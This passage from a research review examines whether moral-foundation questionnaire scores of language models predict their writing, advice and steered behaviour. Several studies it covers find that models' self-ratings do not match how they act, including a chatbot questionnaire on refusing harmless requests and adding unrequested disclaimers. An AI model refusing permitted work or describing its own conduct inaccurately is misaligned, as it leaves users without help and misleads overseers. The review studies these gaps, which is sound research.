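The prompts clearly affected the donations, and Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that questionnaire scores correspond to differences in behaviour. But the donations don't follow the moral scores in any obvious way. The prompt that produced the highest care score led to slightly smaller gifts to needy children than no prompt at all. The loyalty and authority prompts raised donations, while the conservative persona, which should be associated with loyalty and authority, cut them by three quarters. With that persona, the model gave nothing in seven out of ten runs. The researchers call these results somewhat contradictory, and cite a study of people in which American conservatives donated more than liberals.

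The design also can't separate the score from the prompt. A model prompted with a statement that it would sacrifice itself for its country may be generous because of the word "sacrifice" rather than a general concern for loyalty. To show that the scores add information beyond the prompts, the team would have to test whether the scores predict donations under a new set of prompts.

### Do the two persona results agree?

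The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to mean much, though the results appear to conflict. In Simmons's test, text-davinci-002 and 003 had the largest persona effects of any model. On the questionnaire, DaVinci2 moved towards the matching group for only some personas, and DaVinci3 did not adapt.

| | Simmons | Abdulhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Argue for a given verdict in about 50 words | Rate 30 items from 0 to 5 |
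| Persona | Part of the sentence that the model continues | A separate instruction |
| Comparison | The opposite persona | Human groups, and the model without a persona |
| Scores | Five shares that add up to 100% | Five scores that can all rise together |
| Answers | One per prompt | 50 per item, reduced to the majority answer |

The biggest obstacle is the choice of comparison. Simmons measured the direction of a change, while Abdulhai and colleagues measured the distance from a target, and a model can move in the right direction and end up further away. Suppose conservatives average 3.0 on fairness and a model without a persona scores 3.1. If the conservative persona lowers its score to 2.2, its distance from conservatives grows from 0.1 to 0.8, even though it moved in the conservative direction. (These numbers are invented.)

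DaVinci2 probably started near the conservative participants and moved past them when given the conservative persona. Its distance from conservative internet volunteers rose by 1.2, but its distance from liberal ones rose by 2.0. The two student samples show the same pattern. If the model did move past the conservatives, its ratings changed in roughly the direction that Simmons found in the words, and the two methods agree better than the distances suggest.

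The result for DaVinci3 is harder to interpret. Its answers varied little over the 50 repeats, and on five of the first ten items they did not vary at all. Recording only the majority answer also hides some changes. If a liberal persona raised the chance of a "5" on some item from 60% to 90%, the recorded answer would be "5" both times. The published results don't show whether the personas shifted the model's probabilities without changing its score, or whether its writing really was more flexible than its ratings.

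The models followed the theory much more closely than the people in Frimer's replications did. Authority was one of the models' two most consistent foundations, whereas Trager and colleagues report that the Facebook study of people's posts found no link between authority words and authority scores.

So the models were probably imitating what people write *about* liberals and conservatives rather than how liberals and conservatives write. The exaggerated fairness ratings that Abdulhai and colleagues found also suggest this. If dictionaries and questionnaires both pick up the same stereotype, their results can agree on the effect of a persona without providing much evidence about the model's values when it has no persona.

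Agreement is even easier to produce when a persona includes moral foundation scores. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, one prompt gives the model a persona's scores on a scale from 0 to 10, explains what the MFQ-30 measures, and has the model answer it as that persona. The model can produce the expected profile by converting the numbers to the questionnaire's scale. If the same prompt also introduced a writing task, agreement between the scores for the writing and the questionnaire would mainly show that the model can use the numbers it was given.

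A fair test of whether the two measures change together would use the same personas for both tasks, include a condition with no persona, and report the change on each foundation instead of a single distance. The two early studies support only the conclusion that political personas can shift both moral words and moral ratings, usually in the direction people would expect. Nobody has shown that the personas with the largest effect on moral words also have the largest effect on ratings.

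### The reasons models give for their ratings

Kirgis collected ratings and moral language in the same answers, so it can be tested whether the two rank models in the same order. After rating how wrong a scene was, a model could explain its choice on the next line. Kirgis scored these one-sentence justifications with FrameAxis, using words from the eMFD to build an axis for each foundation, and averaged the intensity scores by company.

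Models from xAI used less care and fairness language than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This fits the ratings, in which xAI's models stayed closer to the average American while the newer models from the other three companies moved further in a liberal direction. Kirgis also reports "striking similarities" between the language and the ratings as a whole.

Kirgis judged that similarity by comparing two figures by eye and did not compute a correlation. One figure shows the average intensity of each foundation's language. The other maps the models' ratings using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the models differ most.

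The two figures also show different quantities. The map's horizontal axis mostly reflects loyalty, and its vertical axis contrasts purity with fairness and liberty, so a model's position combines several foundations rather than showing its score on any one. With several companies, several foundations and two mixed axes, some resemblance between the figures is likely even if the data are unrelated.

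The obvious next step is to correlate the models' average ratings for a foundation with the average intensity of their language for that foundation, and then with the intensity for the other four. With 21 models, a correlation of about 0.43 would be significant. If Kirgis compared only the six companies, the correlation between their two rankings would have to be about 0.89. The sample may be smaller than 21, since the paper lists 21 models but, according to its appendix, the map is based on 16 sets of responses.

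Even a high correlation would need careful interpretation, because a justification depends on the rating it explains. A model that has just answered "extremely wrong" is likely to defend that answer in strong words, so the rating and the justification should agree more closely than a questionnaire and a separate essay would.

Low ratings can have the opposite effect. A model might rate the employee who jokes with competitors as "not at all wrong" and explain:

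*Joking about a bad year is not a betrayal of the company.*

This sentence contains "betrayal", a strong word on the loyalty axis, which would raise its intensity score despite the "not". A model that often explains why something isn't disloyal could therefore give low loyalty ratings and still use intense loyalty language. Kirgis's models rated loyalty violations less severely than people did, so this may have happened fairly often.

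### Changing a model from the inside

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, altered the internal activity of 14 open-weight models while the models answered the MFQ-2, rather than giving them personas through instructions. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and came in seven pairs. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

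The team started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and used another language model to expand them to more than 200 short scenes per foundation, which human experts checked. They also wrote scenes in which somebody merely breaks a social convention. At each layer of a model, they recorded its internal state after it had read a scene. That state is a long list of numbers, $h$. As in activation addition, they found a direction for each foundation by subtraction, but they used averages over many scenes:

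$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j.$$

$A$ is the set of scenes about the foundation, and $B$ is a set of contrasting scenes. If the model represents care consistently, other texts about care should also lie further along the care direction.

Yu and colleagues checked this with Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every base model and for all five foundations, posts on a foundation lay further along its direction, on average, than the comparison texts did. The separation at the best layer was small to moderate, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and at the lower end the two groups of texts overlap almost completely. The base models had not been trained to behave as assistants, so they must have learned the distinctions from ordinary text.

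The team used the moral dictionary MFD 2.0 only to help identify what features inside the models were about, and did not score anything the models wrote with it. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal state into many simpler features, of which only a few are active at a time. They looked for the features that lined up best with each foundation's direction and tested whether these were close to the vectors for the matching words in the dictionary.

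The team added a foundation's direction to a model's internal state, or subtracted it, at a range of strengths. They measured the effect with the MFQ-2 questionnaire, which they scored from the probabilities of the model's answers. In 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five foundations, the score for the target foundation rose almost linearly with the strength of the intervention. In tests on four models, intervening on only the ten best-matching features had a larger effect than intervening on the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases.

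This is better evidence than the persona studies provide that topic and endorsement are connected. The directions came from scenes of wrongdoing and could distinguish Reddit posts by subject, and the procedure included no instruction to approve of care or loyalty. Yet making a model's internal activity more like its activity for a text *about* loyalty also made the model rate loyalty higher. Unlike the repeated runs that Nunes and colleagues compared, the intervention created a real difference, which carried over from the vignettes to the questionnaire.

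The count of 68 out of 70 overstates how specific the result is, because it considers only the target foundation. A push that raised every rating would pass the test for all five. This is plausible, because Andersen and Dichas's push towards loyalty raised Gemma 4's authority score by more than its loyalty score. Yu and colleagues also report each result at the layer they had selected for its response to steering, which makes a clean straight line easier to find.

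The size of the effect varied between models. In Mistral-7B, the same relative push changed the MFQ-2 scores about 20 times as much in the instruction-following version as in the base version. In the Qwen models, the instruction-following versions responded only a quarter to a half as much as the base versions. A small change in questionnaire scores may therefore mean that a model's ratings are hard to move, even if the foundation is well represented inside it.

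Yu and colleagues measured the outcomes with ratings and multiple-choice questions: the MFQ-2, a questionnaire on general values, a question about political views and a test of general knowledge. They did not have the altered models write essays. Scoring such essays with a dictionary at each strength of push would show directly whether moral words and moral ratings rise together. Checking discriminant validity would also require scoring the other four foundations each time.

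## Whether questionnaire scores predict the values in a model's advice and everyday answers

Dictionary scores don't distinguish a defence of obedience from an attack on it, so a mismatch between word scores and questionnaire scores may come from the dictionary. If so, the mismatch should shrink when researchers score the text more accurately. If questionnaire scores also fail to match a reader's judgement of the stance the advice takes, the dictionary can't be the only cause.

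Three recent studies compare questionnaire answers with text scored largely without word lists. Only one uses the MFQ. The other two cover general values, personality and chatbot habits, so they test questionnaires as a method but provide no direct evidence about moral foundations.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave models the MFQ and then asked them for advice on moral dilemmas. They also used a sexism questionnaire and a racism questionnaire, each paired with a practical task. The first version of the paper covered 13 models. An enlarged version (Jung and colleagues, 2026) covered 17: two Gemini models and 15 open-weight ones, from Gemma 3 1B to Mistral Large. The researchers sent each item separately and repeated everything five times.

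To test reliability, they changed the questionnaire in three ways and counted how many answers stayed the same. GPT-5 reworded the items, and two researchers corrected the new wording. The other two changes were to reverse the order of the answer options and to end the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". These are the results for the MFQ:

| Change | Average share of answers unchanged | Lowest | Highest |
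|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Options reversed | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Colon replaced by question mark (first 13 models only) | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The rewording result is acceptable, because people also change some answers when the wording changes. Jung and colleagues had 144 Americans answer both versions, and the models' consistency on the MFQ was within the human range. The effect of reversing the options is more worrying, because reversal doesn't change what any item means, yet it changed about two-fifths of the answers, slightly more than rewording did. This measure counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 0 to 5, so the foundation scores may be steadier than these figures suggest.

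The advice task had 227 dilemmas. The researchers took the care, fairness and loyalty dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. For authority and purity, they searched Reddit for posts that resembled MFQ items and had GPT-4o condense them. In one authority dilemma, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an event, and she wonders whether to tell them about it. Advice to keep quiet counts as supporting authority.

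GPT-4o then read each model's advice and decided whether it favoured a given action, opposed it or was ambiguous. A model's score on a foundation is

$$A_f = \frac{\text{dilemmas in which the advice supports } f}{\text{all dilemmas about } f}.$$

Advice to ignore the boss adds nothing to the authority score, however often it mentions the boss.

For each foundation, Jung and colleagues ranked the models by MFQ score and by advice score, then correlated the two rankings. They dropped Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, because it didn't follow the instructions for the practical tasks. The five correlations were all negative or weakly positive. Elsewhere they call a correlation of 0.43 moderate, so the highest of the five was presumably below about 0.4.

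That rules out a close match between MFQ scores and advice in these models, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest one. The models' advice was also very similar, as the scores of the 12 models from the first version show:

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
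| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Purity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Nine of the 12 models scored between 0.25 and 0.28 on authority, a gap of about two dilemmas out of 60. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and found 12 wrong, a rate that would produce about seven errors in 60 dilemmas. Some errors will affect all models equally, but the order of those nine models is probably mostly noise.

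The averages resemble the usual questionnaire profile, with fairness and care at the top. But they depend on which dilemmas the researchers chose, and there is no human advice on the same dilemmas to compare them with.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one loyalty dilemma, a colleague keeps underperforming, and reporting him to the manager counts as the loyal choice, so a model that strongly endorses standing by colleagues would lose loyalty points. In a care dilemma, a gentle dog bites a child, and advice not to put the dog down counts against care. One purity dilemma is about a friend who won't shower, while the MFQ's purity items include ones about God and chastity. Scores labelled "loyalty" or "purity" in the two tasks may therefore disagree because the tasks define the foundations differently.

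On the paper's other two questionnaires, which measure sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to show more bias in practice, with moderate to strong negative correlations. Both results have weaknesses. Jung and colleagues measured sexism in reference letters with word lists, and the list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The list therefore counts "her work" but not "his work", which raises the measured sexism of any model that writes about women with ordinary pronouns.

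In the test for racism, models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and larger models steered Black users towards poorer areas more strongly. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, showed almost no difference, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge of American neighbourhoods needed to steer users. If larger models also give more polished questionnaire answers, size alone could produce a negative correlation between racism in the questionnaire and in the recommendations. Whatever the cause, the questionnaire would mislead a company that relied on it.

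### The probability of value-laden replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce existing replies, without using judge models. Their questionnaires measure ten general values, such as benevolence, power and tradition, and the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. They did not use the MFQ.

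The replies come from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 104 real queries from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people filled in value and personality questionnaires and rated how similar some of the replies were to their own thoughts. Each reply had about 46 raters. A reply counts as a benevolence reply if its similarity ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' benevolence scores.

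The labels therefore come from people who hold the value rather than from readers' impressions of the text. When Han and colleagues tested samples from two older datasets this way, only 5% of the texts in one and 10% in the other matched the values readers had assigned to them. Readers also decided which foundation each of Jung and colleagues' dilemmas was about, and the eMFD is built entirely on readers' impressions.

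Song and colleagues scored each value or trait $v$ by averaging the log-probabilities of its replies, first within each query and then over the queries:

$$L_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{q=1}^{n_v} \bar\ell_{v,q}.$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of queries with at least one reply linked to $v$, and $\bar\ell_{v,q}$ is the average log-probability of the linked replies to query $q$. A reply's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives exactly that reply to the query. They then ranked the values within each model and compared this ranking with the questionnaire ranking. This tests profile agreement, whereas Jung and colleagues tested model-order agreement. The table gives the rank correlations averaged over the eight models.

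| Comparison | Ten values | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Two questionnaires on the same values agree far better than either agrees with the replies. The first row sets a high upper limit for comparison, since the short questionnaires are largely cut-down versions of the long ones. Individual models also vary widely around the averages. On values, the correlation between the replies and the long questionnaire was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. On traits it ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, but with only five traits to rank, differences this large can easily arise by chance.

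The reply score penalizes long replies because it adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. A 40-token reply averaging −1.5 per token scores −60, while a more predictable 60-token reply averaging −1.2 scores −72. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores per token, and the gap remained significant.

A second problem, similar to the one with raw eMFD profiles, is that the formula doesn't compare a reply with the other replies to the same query, so a value can rank high because its replies are easy for any model to predict. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than on the long questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. This difference could be a real tendency of the models or a property of these particular replies.

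The labels are also noisy. Han and colleagues tested 7,800 correlations between replies and traits, and 836 passed their threshold. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs, or roughly 330 of the 7,800, would pass by chance. So up to two-fifths of the labels could be due to chance, which would lower any correlation with the questionnaires.

But the labels have some validity. Song and colleagues derived them from four-fifths of the human raters and tested them on the rest, who identified more with replies whose labels matched their own questionnaire profiles. So in people, the questionnaires do predict which realistic replies somebody will agree with. The correlation of 0.31 probably understates the link in models, though noise alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

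### Recognising what an item measures

Song and colleagues also asked why models look so consistent on questionnaires. They showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the questionnaires, but 0.09 on the realistic replies. The link to agreeableness is obvious in a questionnaire item about having "a forgiving nature", but not in a reply to somebody who is unsure whether to bring his girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing, even if agreeable people identify with that reply.

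To test whether such cues explain the consistency, the researchers rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of somebody who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. They measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depends on which trait or value an item belongs to. For personality, this share fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. For values, it fell from 53% to 43%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

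The rewritten items remained fairly recognisable, with F1 scores of 0.68 for personality and 0.63 for values, so the experiment reduced the cues without removing them. Rewriting may also have made some items worse measures of their trait, which would by itself lower consistency. But it raised the average agreement between questionnaires and replies, and worse items shouldn't have that effect.

The MFQ looks at least as easy to recognise, because its items mention cruelty, unfair treatment, loyalty and respect for authority by name. None of these studies measured how well models recognise MFQ items or rewrote the MFQ in this way, so we don't know how much of a model's moral profile would stay the same if it were rewritten.

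Demographic personas produced a similar gap. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for instance, a man, a person over 80 or a left-wing voter, and compared the change in values with real differences in the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average similarity over eight personas was 0.60 for the long value questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. The personas did change the reply probabilities, but not in the way that people differ. This is a failure of change agreement, so a persona's effect on a model's questionnaire answers is poor evidence about how the model will write in that role.

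### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Perhaps questionnaires fail with models because psychologists wrote them about human lives. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The answers to the 240 direct statements grouped into five traits (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), none of which is a moral foundation.

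The final 100-item questionnaire was extremely consistent, with alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary user requests, sampled each answer five times, and had 151 people rate a selection of 300 answers on the five traits. Three judge models rated all 2,500. These are correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
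|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well about how the models behave, but the models' own ratings matched neither. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because observers agreed on that trait most. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was the only trait for which self-ratings showed a noticeable link with human ratings, and the confidence interval included zero. Self-rated verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

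With 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average over the five traits is more precise, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The study therefore shows that rewriting a questionnaire around chatbots isn't enough to make it predictive. The MFQ's human subject matter, such as a loyalty item about pride in one's country, could still cause additional problems.

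### Rival explanations of the gap

Blunt items may trigger safety training, an explanation that Jung and colleagues propose but don't test. A model is likely to firmly reject "Women are too easily offended", while a request for a reference letter doesn't look like a test of sexism. Their results partly fit this explanation, because the clearest negative correlations came from the sexism and racism questionnaires, which have the most offensive items. Most MFQ items are inoffensive, so for moral foundations the effect is more likely to be a general tendency towards agreeable answers than outright refusal.

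Song and colleagues come closer to a test by comparing four base models with their instruction-following versions. The further training raised the questionnaire scores for kind and cooperative values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but raised the matching reply scores in only seven. It also made answers to the original value items more consistent, with the consistent share of the variation rising from 42% to 61%, but did not do so for the disguised items. These results support the idea that training shapes recognisable self-descriptions more than it shapes ordinary replies. With only four pairs of models, though, the evidence is suggestive at best, and the study found no consistent pattern of this kind for personality.

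The answer format could also be responsible. A rating task forces a model to pick a number, and the way it does this across rating tasks may have little to do with how it writes prose. Contreras found a large format effect within the questionnaire itself, where the models' ranking on direct statements was unrelated to their ranking on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies (a correlation of −0.07). But format can't explain everything, since Nunes and colleagues found little connection even between two sets of ratings. None of the three studies presents identical content both as a rating and as an open request, which would be needed to isolate the effect of format.

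It is also possible that models have no general level of deference or care for a questionnaire to measure. A model might tell Julia to respect her boss's decision and tell another user to report his boss for fraud, and both could be good advice. Song and colleagues found that the probabilities of replies linked to the same value were no more alike than those of random groups of replies, as one would expect if the probabilities depended entirely on context. Differences in length and topic could have hidden a real pattern, but the pattern was small even in the human ratings, where such differences matter less.

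Contreras's data are evidence against a purely contextual explanation. If models' behaviour had no stable element, people who rated a small sample of answers wouldn't agree with judge models that rated all of them. Average behaviour seems to differ between models on at least some traits, and the self-ratings don't track those differences. Jung and colleagues could test this for moral advice by splitting the 60 dilemmas in half and checking whether models that side with authority in one half also do so in the other.

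Finally, the judge model may be wrong. This could matter a lot in Jung and colleagues' study, where one judge scored advice that barely differed between models. But judge error can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues used no judge and Contreras used human raters, and both still found weak links.

Judge models can also create agreement where there is none. In Contreras's study, self-rated responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, and controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the link with the judge models. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant, before any correction for the number of tests. Still, a researcher who had checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that it worked for responsiveness. The same could happen in a study that validates MFQ scores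 with a judge model, so such a study should include some human ratings.

The explanations are compatible, and several are probably true. The explanation that models recognise the questionnaire items has the best experimental support, although that evidence comes from studies of values and personality rather than moral foundations. The effects of format and context are still hard to separate.

### The case for questionnaires

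Jung and colleagues found that scores on different questionnaires were related in the ways psychologists would expect. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.53, authority with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness with hostile sexism at −0.28. These figures come from the 13 models in the paper's first version, too few for any of the three correlations to be clearly distinguishable from zero. All three go in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

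So MFQ scores may help predict how a model will answer other questionnaires. This is a limited kind of validity, and a model could show it just by recognizing sexist, racist and authoritarian statements as ones to reject. Its scores on the different questionnaires would then be related, whatever it writes in a reference letter.

A better argument for questionnaires is that their items can be made more like real use. Han and colleagues gave the Value Portrait replies to 44 models and asked how similar each reply was to the model's "own thoughts". They used six versions of the prompt, three of them with the options reversed. The models generally scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on tradition, power and achievement. The content is realistic and the labels come from people's measured values, but the model answers by picking a number, so the result is still a self-rating.

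Researchers could build the same kind of test for moral foundations. They would ask people who have completed the MFQ-2 to rate replies to real requests for advice, and keep only the replies whose link to a foundation holds up in a second group of people. They could then check which of those replies a model's own advice most resembles. This test would start from a known link between the replies and people's questionnaire scores, which Jung and colleagues' dilemmas don't have. It would need human raters because a language model can't yet be assumed to identify correctly which replies express a value. When Han and colleagues first had GPT-4o write replies to express particular values, only about 11% matched the intended value.
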